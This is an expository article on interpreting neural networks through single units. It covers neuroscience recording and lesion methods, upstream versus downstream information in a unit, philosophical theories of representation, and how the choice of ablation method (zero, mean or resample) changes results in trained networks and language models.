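# What Ablating or Clustering Single Units Reveals About a Neural Network, and How Upstream and Downstream Information in a Unit Differ

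## Background on units, recordings and lesions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It consists of many small parts, called units, and the connections between them. A training algorithm sets the strengths of those connections from examples, and nobody decides beforehand what each unit will do. To learn how the network works, researchers therefore have to study it after training, much as a physiologist studies a brain.

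Two common ways to study a neural network through its units are to disable single units and see what goes wrong, and to group units that behave alike. Either way, the researcher needs some idea of what a unit's function is. "Function" could mean what makes the unit active (its upstream side) or what its activity changes (its downstream side).

### Units, weights and loss

The plainest kind of network is a stack of layers. Numbers come in at one end, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last list is the output. A unit is one position in such a list. The route through a single unit looks like this:

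inputs → incoming weights → sum → nonlinearity → activation → outgoing weights → output → loss

A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results, usually together with a constant. It then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear function or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and the outgoing weights carry it to the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply one small pattern of weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map or channel. Researchers usually count the whole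 map as one unit.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two units A and B, and one output. The inputs are 2 and 1. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and its activation is 1. Unit B has incoming weights 0.5 and 1, so its sum and activation are both 2. The outgoing weights are 3 for A and −1 for B, so the output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (1 − 2)² = 1.

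A partial derivative measures how much one quantity changes, relative to a small change in another, when everything else is held fixed. Raising A's activation a from 1 to 1.01 raises the output y from 1 to 1.03, three times as much, so the partial derivative of y with respect to a, written ∂y/∂a, is 3. The loss L falls from 1 to about 0.94, roughly six times as much in the opposite direction, so ∂L/∂a = −6. We can also take the derivative of A's activation with respect to an input. A small change in the first input changes A's activation by the same amount, so this derivative is 1. If the inputs had made A's sum negative, it would be 0, because ReLU would hold the activation at zero.

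Training uses these quantities. An algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. However, derivatives only describe the effects of small changes. Setting A's activation to zero is a large change that lowers the output to −2 and raises the loss to 16, whereas extrapolating the slope of −6 over the whole change would give a loss of 7.

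### Recording

Neuroscientists had to study networks of cells without being able to read the connection strengths directly, and they developed two methods that researchers have since borrowed to study artificial networks. The first is recording, in which the experimenter places an electrode by a single cell, presents a series of stimuli, and notes when the cell fires.

The best-known case is Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), a study of the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They had started with spots of light and dark, and the cells did not fire. In 1958, several hours into recording from one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in the history *The life of the cortical column*. The cell responded to lines, and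 the edge of the slide, rather than the dot, had set it off by casting a faint moving line onto the retina.

A recording shows how selective a cell or unit is, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class or concept than to the others. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the angle of a line, researchers can plot the response against the angle to get a tuning curve. In a survey of what the study of artificial networks can take from neuroscience, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list many units characterised by their selectivity, including units selective for airplanes, for curves at particular orientations and for the sentiment of a text. Recording is far easier in an artificial network than in a cat because researchers can read every activation.

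Recordings can show that a unit's activation carries information about a concept, but no amount of recorded data can show that this information affects what the network does next. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word.

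### Lesions and double dissociation

The other method is to study lesions, by finding out which abilities are lost when illness, accident or surgery damages or removes part of the brain. William Scoville and Brenda Milner tested nine patients after surgeons had removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. In *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957), they reported that recent memory was lastingly impaired whenever the removal extended far enough back to damage the hippocampus, and that the impairment was worse when more of the hippocampus had been removed.

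Amnesic patients of this kind can often repeat a string of digits as well as anybody. That suggests separate systems for short-term and long-term memory, but Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that another account fits equally well. Perhaps information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so that long-term memory needs everything short-term memory does, plus some further process. Damage to that further process alone would then produce exactly these patients. Or one task may simply be harder than the other. Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, whichever part it was, while a simpler maze habit survived losses of as much as 50 per cent. The difference in difficulty can explain this result without a special region for complex mazes.

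In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, which he named double dissociation. The test is met when removing part A harms task A and spares task B, while removing part B does the reverse. In the memory case, the second half of the evidence came from patients with a particular left-hemisphere injury. *Fractionation of human memory* describes them as having normal long-term memory, although some could repeat back no more than two digits of a telephone number. We would not expect this if long-term memory depended on an intact short-term store.

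*Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* (Goodale, Meenan and colleagues, 1994) gives a clear example of the design, because two patients did the same two tasks with the same twelve flat wooden shapes. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged DF's brain low on the outer side of the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain. Strokes had damaged RV's brain higher up, where the occipital and parietal lobes meet. In the first task, the patients judged whether two shapes were the same or different. RV was right 90 per cent of the time when matching shapes lay at the same angle and 80 per cent when the angle varied, while DF could not do the task. In the second task, they picked the shapes up between finger and thumb. DF, much like a healthy volunteer, chose stable grip points on a line that ran close to the shape's centre of mass. RV often chose unstable points and corrected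 the grip only after touching the object.

Goodale and colleagues concluded that both visual pathways receive information about shape, but that one uses it to recognise objects and the other to guide the hand. Recordings of shape selectivity would not have revealed this difference, because electrodes in monkeys find cells selective for particular objects or shapes in both of the corresponding regions. The anatomical part of the conclusion is less secure, because DF's injury came from lack of oxygen, which causes diffuse damage. Goodale and colleagues call the mapping from DF's deficits to one pathway tentative.

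A double dissociation does not prove that two functions are separate, though Teuber thought it amounted to "conclusive proof". Davies treats it as ordinary evidence, which supports whichever theory explains it best. McClelland and Lupyan give a counterexample from artificial networks in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained one undivided network to form past tenses, both regular ones like "liked" and exceptions, and it reached 100 per cent on each. When they deleted 80 per cent of the connections before training, the network scored 75 per cent on regular verbs and 22 per cent on exceptions. When they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60 per cent of the time during training, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it, the network scored 38 per cent on regular verbs and 97 per cent on exceptions. By the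 usual reasoning, these results would show that rules and exceptions have separate systems, but a single system handled both.

Neither impairment was a lesion to a particular part of a finished network, but an earlier model by David Plaut, which McClelland and Lupyan summarise, was damaged in this way. Plaut's network mapped written words to meanings through two sets of connections, one running straight forward and the other forming loops. Concrete words had more features of meaning and made better use of the loops. Damage to the forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the loops hurt concrete words more. This double dissociation reflected a real difference in what the two sets of connections contributed, but neither set was a module for one kind of word.

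Ablation is the artificial counterpart of the lesion. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with a value that no longer depends on the input, most simply zero. Millière and Buckner recount that early researchers often disabled units at random to study general properties of networks, and found that performance tended to decline gradually as they disabled more units. Later researchers targeted particular units with suspected roles. Ablation is a much cleaner experiment than a biological lesion because the researcher can remove exactly one unit, test the network on thousands of inputs, then restore the unit and remove the next.

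### Locating, predicting and stating the procedure

People who ablate or record from units usually say they want to know what the network computes. That can mean at least three things, each with a different standard of evidence.

The most modest is locating, which means finding the part of the network that a behaviour depends on. A researcher might do this by removing a unit and seeing that the network no longer labels trains correctly. Predicting is more demanding, because it means saying in advance what an intervention will do, even one that nobody has tried. Prediction and control are among the usual marks of understanding in neuroscience, according to He and colleagues. Stating the procedure the network carries out is the most demanding. Millière and Buckner describe this as explaining a behaviour through a series of computational steps on the input. Brain researchers have long made a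 similar division. Teuber (1972), in *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, separated questions of "where", "when", "what" and "how", and saw considerable progress on "where" and "when".

A cash register is the example He and colleagues use to explain the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps by which it solves it, and the hardware that carries out those steps. The register's problem is addition. If it works in decimal, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries a one to the next column when they total more than nine. Suppose a technician finds a component without which the totals come out wrong. The technician then knows that addition depends on this part, but not how the machine adds. Someone who knows the procedure, and knows that this component does the carrying, can predict which sums will fail without it. For example,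 27 + 15 will come to 32, while 21 + 15 will still come to 36. A technician might also learn to predict failures from a long list of past ones, without understanding carrying. A correct prediction is therefore better evidence of understanding the more the new case differs from those on the list.

Finding which parts of a system a behavior depends on does not reveal how the system produces that behavior. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this on a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference,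 and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording doubted that the pattern would carry over to other games, so the results were also a poor basis for prediction.

Recording was also misleading. Some transistors showed strong tuning to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five shown had a direct role in setting it. Neither the lesion map nor the tuning curves led to an engineer's account of the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, has the arithmetic circuit add the contents of two registers, stores the result, and fetches the next instruction.

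An engineered chip differs in many ways from a trained network, so we can infer little about units from the proportions of vital and dispensable transistors. Jonas and Kording also partly blame the choice of behaviour, since starting a video game requires many operations at once. They suggest that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step.

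## Upstream and downstream information in a unit

Recording from a unit shows us its upstream side, while removing it mainly shows us its downstream side. Two short equations express this difference exactly.

### Definitions

Let x be the network's input, h the activation of one unit, r the activations of the other units in its layer, and y the output. Then

h = f(x)

y = g(h, r)

The function f covers everything between the input and the unit, and g covers everything between the unit's layer and the output. In a plain stack of layers, h and r together determine the output. If some connections skip the layer, r must also include what they carry.

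Upstream information is what we can learn about a unit from f, such as which inputs activate it, how strongly they do so, and which small changes to an input would alter the activation. Tuning curves and the derivative ∂h/∂x are examples. Downstream information is what we can learn from g, such as which outputs change when the activation changes, in which direction and by how much. The derivatives ∂y/∂h and ∂L/∂h are examples. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) make the same distinction in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Their upstream measures compare units by how they respond to variations in the input, and their downstream measures by how variations in their activations affect the output.

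Changing all of a unit's outgoing weights in a finished network of this kind would leave recordings from the unit exactly the same, because f does not involve anything after the unit. But the unit's downstream effect can depend on what the other units are doing, because g also depends on r. Suppose there is only one other unit, and the output is ReLU(h − r). Raising h from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 when r is 0, but does nothing when r is 5, because h − r stays negative. Since the input determines r, the unit's downstream effect can differ between inputs, so anyone measuring it has to choose which inputs to use.

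A unit's contribution is the part of an output that we credit to it on a given input, and it depends on both f and g. In the simplest case, the unit feeds the output directly through a weight w and its contribution is w × h, so an activation of 5 and a weight of −2 give a contribution of −10. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) that the activations of ReLU units don't show this sign, because they are never negative. For example, a unit can be highly active on an image of a panda and still lower the score for "panda".

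### Receptive fields and projective fields

The distinction between upstream and downstream information in a cell came from a puzzle about vision. Researchers generally assumed that the line-sensitive cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats detect the boundaries of objects. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, notes for a computational neuroscience course, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) gave two reasons to doubt this. First, boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer oriented bars and edges. Second, the cells also respond, though less vigorously, to textures and gradual changes in brightness, and these weaker responses might carry useful information.

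Gradual changes in brightness could reveal the curvature of a surface. At any point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The amounts of bending in these two directions are called the principal curvatures. On a cylinder, one of them is zero because the surface is straight along its length. Principal curvatures are hard to estimate from an image because shading also depends on where the light comes from and how the surface is turned towards the viewer. Computer vision had methods for doing this, but Sejnowski and Lehky thought these relied on biologically implausible assumptions.

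In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) used a learning algorithm to train a network to work out surface curvatures from images of simple geometrical surfaces. They then examined the receptive fields of its units. A receptive field is the pattern and region of input to which a cell or unit responds. These fields were surprisingly similar to those of the cortical cells that researchers commonly took for edge or bar detectors. Nobody had previously associated such receptive fields with shading. Someone who recorded from these units without knowing the network's task would probably have concluded that the network detected edges.

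Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone. It is also important to know its connections to neurons at later stages of processing, which they called its "projective field". This term is a little narrower than downstream information, which covers the unit's influence all the way to the output or the loss.

The experiment shows that receptive fields of this kind can arise in a system that computes curvature, though not that cells in the cat's cortex compute it. Finding such a receptive field is therefore weak evidence for edge detection unless something is known about where the cell's signals go. In 1987 that was hard to find out, and Sejnowski and Lehky remarked that even the patterns of connectivity in the cerebral cortex were uncertain. In an artificial network, the outgoing weights are as easy to read as the incoming ones,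 but according to Melander and colleagues, most methods for interpreting these networks still concentrate on activations, which reflect only the receptive field.

### A network with four units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the two kinds of information can come apart. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are independent of each other and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Four units copy the inputs, and two outputs combine the units:

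h1 = h2 = x1 and h3 = h4 = x2

yA = h1 + h3 and yB = h2 − h4

The table lists every possible case and what happens to each output when a researcher removes one unit by setting its activation to zero.

| x1 | x2 | h1 and h2 | h3 and h4 | yA | yB | yA without h1 | yB without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
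| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Grouping the units by their recorded activations gives the pairs {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. The activations within each pair are identical, while those of h1 and h3 are uncorrelated. More data will not separate h1 from h2, because they compute the same function of the input. Grouping the units by which output changes when each activation is changed gives {h1, h3}, which affect only yA, and {h2, h4}, which affect only yB. Units h2 and h4 are grouped together even though they push yB in opposite directions, because this grouping ignores the sign of the effect.

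Removing h1 makes yA too low by 1 whenever x1 is 1 and does not change yB. Removing h2 makes yB too low by 1 on the same inputs and does not change yA. This is a double dissociation between two units that carry exactly the same information. The deficits of patients DF and RV suggested a similar dissociation between the brain's two visual pathways.

The damage from removing a unit also depends on upstream information, because setting an activation to zero takes away the unit's contribution, which depends on how active the unit was. Removing h1 or h3 harms the same output, but removing h1 does so when x1 is 1, and removing h3 does so when x2 is 1. A researcher can therefore tell all four units apart by recording the damage to each output on each input, but not by keeping only one overall score, because removing any one of the four adds the same average squared error, 0.5, to the total.

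The groups found from recorded activations also depend on the test inputs. If x1 and x2 were equal in every example, all four activations would match, and clustering by activation would put the units into a single group. Clustering by outgoing weights would still give two groups, {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}.

Training may not produce such an extreme case, but upstream and downstream measures also disagree in trained networks. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the groups of units that the two kinds of measure produced in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

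The strength of a unit's activation can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output, too. Suppose the network has a third input x3, also 0 or 1, and two more units. Unit h5 has an activation of 0.001 × x3 and an outgoing weight of 1,000 to yA. Unit h6 has an activation of 1,000 × x3 and outgoing weights of zero. Removing h5 lowers yA by 1 whenever x3 is 1, as much as removing h1 does when x1 is 1. Removing h6 changes nothing. The two activations are perfectly correlated, so selectivity for x3 can't be used to predict this difference either.

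Looking only at the outgoing weights would be no better. The outgoing weight of h5 is a thousand times that of h1, yet the two units contribute equally when they are active. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 makes its activation a thousand times larger without changing any of the network's outputs. The size of a unit's activation therefore doesn't show how important the unit is compared with its neighbours.

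### Early and late, decodable and used, correlation and cause

Every unit between a network's input and output has both an upstream and a downstream side. The four units above all sit in the same layer. In an image classifier, a unit in the first layer has downstream effects through all the later layers, and a unit in the last layer before the output depends on all the earlier ones. Depth changes which side is easier to study. Near the input, f is short and we can often read it from the weights. Near the output, the same is true of g. This makes it easy to describe early units by what drives them and late units by what they do, and then mistakenly compare the descriptions as if they were of the same kind.

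The difference between decodable and used information, which Millière and Buckner illustrated with the letters in the pond, is closer to the distinction between upstream and downstream information. Researchers often test whether information is decodable by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. A probe could recover x3 from h6 without error even though the network doesn't use that information.

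Whether information can be decoded from a unit thus depends on what happens upstream, and the network uses that information only if the unit has a downstream effect. The network uses the information in both h1 and h2, and the important difference between these units is what it uses that information for. A unit can also have a downstream effect without carrying any information. If a unit's activation is 1 on every input, nothing about the input can be decoded from it, but removing it may shift every output.

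Millière and Buckner describe a method by Ravfogel and colleagues that tests whether a network uses a concept, but can still miss what each unit is used for. The researchers train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations, then remove the component of the activations that the probe relied on. They repeat this on what remains until no linear probe can recover the concept. If the network then performs worse, they infer that it had been using the concept. Applied to x1 in the four-unit network, the procedure would wipe out both h1 and h2, since a probe can recover x1 from either. Both outputs would get worse, and the researchers would correctly conclude that the network uses x1, but they would not learn that h1 serves one output and h2 the other.

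Upstream and downstream information are both causal. Millière and Buckner rely on the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. By this standard, x1 is a cause of h1, and h1 is a cause of yA. A researcher can still make mistakes in studying either side of the unit. For example, if x1 and x2 were always equal in the test data, h1 would correlate perfectly with x2, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that x2 drives h1. Changing one input at a time would expose the mistake.

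Correlation can also mislead on the downstream side. Over the four equally likely cases in the table, h1 and h2 each have a correlation of about 0.71 with yA, but h2 has no effect on yA. They correlate because x1 drives both h2 and yA. Showing that yA does not depend on h2 requires changing h2 while holding the other units fixed.

### What a unit represents

Researchers who find that a unit responds to red things often also say that it represents red. Whether this further claim is true depends on what makes something a representation. Lange and colleagues end their study by asking whether neural representations are defined by their inputs or their outputs. Philosophers have debated much the same question about brains since the 1980s.

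Millière and Buckner, drawing on work by Harding, give three conditions that mainstream theories set for representation. To represent a feature, a pattern of activation must carry information about it, must influence the system's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and must be capable of misrepresenting it. The first condition concerns upstream information and the second concerns downstream information. The third requires that a representation can be wrong, which rules out the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a piece of crumpled paper that blows down the street and looks, from the corner of the eye, like a cat. On the simplest theory, the state this causes means "cat or crumpled paper", so no mistake has occurred.

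The best-developed way around this problem is teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents through biological functions. In the usual version, a part's function is what past selection favoured it for. A part can fail to carry out its function, which is how these theories allow for misrepresentation. Their proponents mainly disagree about whether to explain what a state represents by what it responds to or by what the rest of the system does with it.

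To see what the theories imply for h1 and h2, suppose the four-unit network controls a simple animal, and x1 is 1 when something red is in front of the animal. Output yA drives feeding, and yB sets how tightly the animal grips. Where the animal learned, red things were both edible and slippery.

#### Dretske and indication

Fred Dretske's theory starts with upstream information. A state indicates a condition if, given certain background conditions, that condition has a probability of one whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. In Dretske's example, if people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, the sound no longer indicates a visitor. A state represents what it has the function of indicating. Roughly, it acquires this function when learning or evolution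 recruits it because it indicates that condition and causes some movement. Later, or in a different environment, the state can occur without the condition, and then it misrepresents.

The units h1 and h2 indicate exactly the same things, since they are active on exactly the same occasions. It is less clear whether they represent the same thing, because of a difficulty that Dretske himself raised. Certain ocean bacteria that cannot live with oxygen contain tiny magnets, which draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment that has little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. The bacteria have then misrepresented their surroundings if the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have made no error if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The history of selection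 fits both descriptions, because the magnets indicated oxygen-free water by indicating the direction of the field.

The same ambiguity affects h1, which indicated that something was edible by indicating that it was red. Units h1 and h2 represent the same thing if learning recruited both for indicating red, but different things if it recruited h1 for indicating edible things and h2 for indicating slippery ones.

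Dretske replied that a creature has determinate representations only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant feature. The state then couldn't represent a fixed list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete at death, when learning stops. Dretske's reply is even weaker for an artificial network, because a network usually stops learning when its training ends, and h1 has only one way to detect edible things.

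#### Millikan and consumers

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the idea with a monkey's alarm call. One monkey, the producer, makes the call, and another, the consumer, hears it and responds. The consumer's behaviour determines what the call means, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour is appropriate.

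Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog will snap at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. On Millikan's theory, the visual state that triggers the snap represents frog food, because snapping helped the prey-catching system survive only when it fed the frog's ancestors. The state only had to coincide with food often enough to be useful, a much weaker requirement than Dretske's probability of one.

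On this account, h1 and h2 represent different things even though their activations are the same for every possible input. The feeding system uses h1, and feeding succeeded only when the red thing was edible, so h1 represents something edible. The gripping system uses h2, which represents something slippery. If the animal meets an edible red fruit with dry, rough skin, h1 represents it correctly but h2 misrepresents it.

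Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the sensation, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents a place without snorf, and that nothing in the kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

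Millikan accepts the implication and argues that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. For instance, a food's being nutritious is invisible and cannot itself cause a perception, but a tortoise can presumably still think that there is food in a certain direction. Karen Neander and others reply that this fits poorly with the science of vision, according to which the brain represents an object's visible surface before its hidden properties.

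The objection matters in practice to anyone who labels units. The label "edible" helps explain why h1 leads to feeding when it activates, but it is a poor guide to what activates h1, since a red stone will do so and a blue berry will not.

#### Garson and Papineau on effects

Lange and colleagues cite Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* for the view that a representation's causal role in later behaviour defines it. Garson and Papineau's own position is more specific, because only the effects that explain why the animal kept the connection count.

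Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it tries to eat red things but not when it tries blue ones, so the synapse (the connection between two neurons) from the "red" neuron survives and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears. Garson and Papineau say that the surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, because the rat's brain kept it for that effect. On the orthodox view, which follows Millikan, its activity represents something edible. In support, they cite research suggesting that dopamine, released after an unexpected reward, strengthens the synapses that took part in the rewarded behaviour.

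This version transfers most easily to artificial networks, since it allows functions to arise during a single lifetime of learning. But training adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and it isn't obvious that this counts as selection. Garson and Papineau face a similar question about what selection is. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury pointed out that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks hardness is the rocks' function. Garson and Papineau answer that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Synapses compete in this way, but a rock's rate of erosion doesn't affect its neighbours. Garson and Papineau also count the strengthening of one group of synapses over another as selection, which is closer to how an algorithm adjusts weights.

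If training does count, h1 and h2 have different functions, because training preserved h1's connection for its effect on feeding and h2's for its effect on grip. What the units represent is still an open question. Neander accepts the same account of selection, but she holds that a state represents what its producer has the function of responding to. On her view, the surviving synapse in the rat represents red, and so would h1 and h2. Garson and Papineau have reservations about her approach, but they don't try to settle the matter because their argument about learning doesn't depend on it.

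Rosa Cao raises the objection that bears most directly on single units. She argues that single neurons are too small to represent much, because small groups of cells have hardly any access to anything beyond the neighbouring cells. A receiving neuron can register how much neurotransmitter has arrived, but not that there is a berry ahead. In the four-unit network, yA receives only a 0 or a 1 from h1. Garson and Papineau reply that Cao assumes without sufficient evidence that a signal must be about its nearest cause. If content depends on what the consumer needs in order to succeed, a single synapse can represent something edible. This reply answers Cao only if we already accept the consumer approach, and accepting it brings back the problem of the kimu.

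#### Functions without a history

Another account of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systemic, does not depend on history. It defines a part's function as whatever the part contributes to the activity of the whole system being analysed. This is much closer to what ablation experiments investigate, and on this view the function of h1 is simply to add x1 to yA. The account's weakness is that it has no obvious way to account for malfunction. Suppose somebody sets h1's outgoing weight to zero after training. The systemic account implies that h1 no longer has the function of causing feeding. On Garson and Papineau's account, h1 still has that function but fails to perform it, much as a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Some defenders of the systemic account answer that malfunction is just statistically unusual functioning, and others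 that biology does not need the concept.

The historical accounts also have a drawback, at least for people who study finished networks. Two networks with identical weights could represent different things because they were trained differently, and researchers could not detect the difference by recording or ablation. Philosophers who favour these accounts generally accept that physical replicas can differ in what they represent.

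However, the loud unit h6 would not represent x3 under any of the teleological theories. It indicates x3 perfectly, but it has never caused any behaviour, no consumer has ever used it, and training cannot have kept it for its effects because it has none.

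## What an ablation measures

An ablation experiment compares a network's performance before and after a researcher fixes one unit's activation. Call the measure of performance M, the unit's activation hᵢ and the replacement value c. The effect of ablating unit i is then

effect = M(network) − M(network with hᵢ set to c)

and researchers average it over a set of inputs. If M is accuracy, a positive effect means that the ablation did harm.

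The result depends on c, on M and on the inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-recognition network, notes that researchers often leave all three choices unstated. The choice of c has caused the most trouble, and there are several common options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
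- Resample ablation copies the activation that the unit has on another input, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation copies it from an altered version of the same input, such as the same sentence with different names.
- Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first three methods total, because the new value contains no information about the input. The last two are partial, because a noisy copy of an activation still resembles the original, and a sentence with different names still has the same grammar.

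If a unit feeds the output directly through a weight w, replacing its activation h with a constant c changes its contribution to the output from w × h to w × c. Zero ablation therefore removes the whole contribution, while mean ablation removes only the part that differs from its average. For example, if a unit's activation is 5 on every input, setting it to zero may disrupt the computation downstream, but setting it to its mean changes nothing.

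*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that fixing a unit at a constant c has the same effect as deleting the unit and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. Zero and mean ablation therefore differ only in those biases, but that difference can determine the result of the ablation.

### One unit under three replacements

A hypothetical unit detects dogs. Its activation is 10 on photographs of dogs and 0 on all others. Photographs of dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so the unit's mean activation is 1. The network uses the activation as its "dog" score and labels a photograph "dog" if the score is above 0.5. The intact network never makes a mistake.

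| Replacement | Dogs labelled correctly | Others labelled correctly | Overall accuracy | Average squared change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | 0% | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Mean | 100% | 0% | 10% | 9 |
| Resample | 10% | 90% | 82% | 18 |

With zero ablation, the network misses every dog, and its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. With mean ablation, every photograph gets a score of 1, so the network classifies them all as dogs and its accuracy falls by 90 points. Yet mean ablation has the smallest effect of the three if M is the squared change in the score. The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the inputs are all dog photographs, mean ablation appears harmless while zero ablation makes every answer wrong. The reverse is true for the other photographs.

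### Zero and mean ablation in trained networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared zero ablation with mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ablated more and more feature maps, setting each to either zero or its average over the training set, and tracked accuracy. Mean ablation lowered accuracy significantly more, so they used zero in the rest of the study, including the experiments in which they found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

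This is surprising because the mean seems less disruptive. It leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged, and it is the constant closest to the unit's activations in squared distance. Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a unit at a value it hardly ever takes would probably hurt performance drastically.

They did not explain the result, but the dog detector suggests a reason. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, so zero may be its most common output, and it may almost never output its mean. Setting many feature maps to their means at once would also give the next layer faint signs of many different things in every image.

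Zero isn't always a natural value for units in language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports how much accuracy models lost on grammar tests when researchers ablated selected units. The correlation between the losses under zero ablation and mean ablation was 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The five models with high correlations had average activations very close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same number. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero.

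The choice of ablation method sometimes changes the size of an effect but not the overall conclusion. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed five components that Llama-3.1-8B relied on for mathematics. Its performance on a set of word problems fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, compared with about 6 per cent for five random components. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger difference between methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating neurons associated with language lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual ablation but only 6.2 with mean ablation. Accuracy on other kinds of tasks fell by less than a point with either method.

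### Scores for circuits

The choice matters more when researchers replace most of the network at once, as they do when testing a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that supposedly carries out a particular task. Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, a small network of ordinary units that processes each word separately.

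Researchers can ablate a circuit to see whether the task needs it (necessity), or ablate everything else to see whether the circuit can do the task alone (sufficiency). A well-known example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2023 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. When they kept only the circuit and set the rest of the model's activations to their mean values, 87 per cent of this gap remained.

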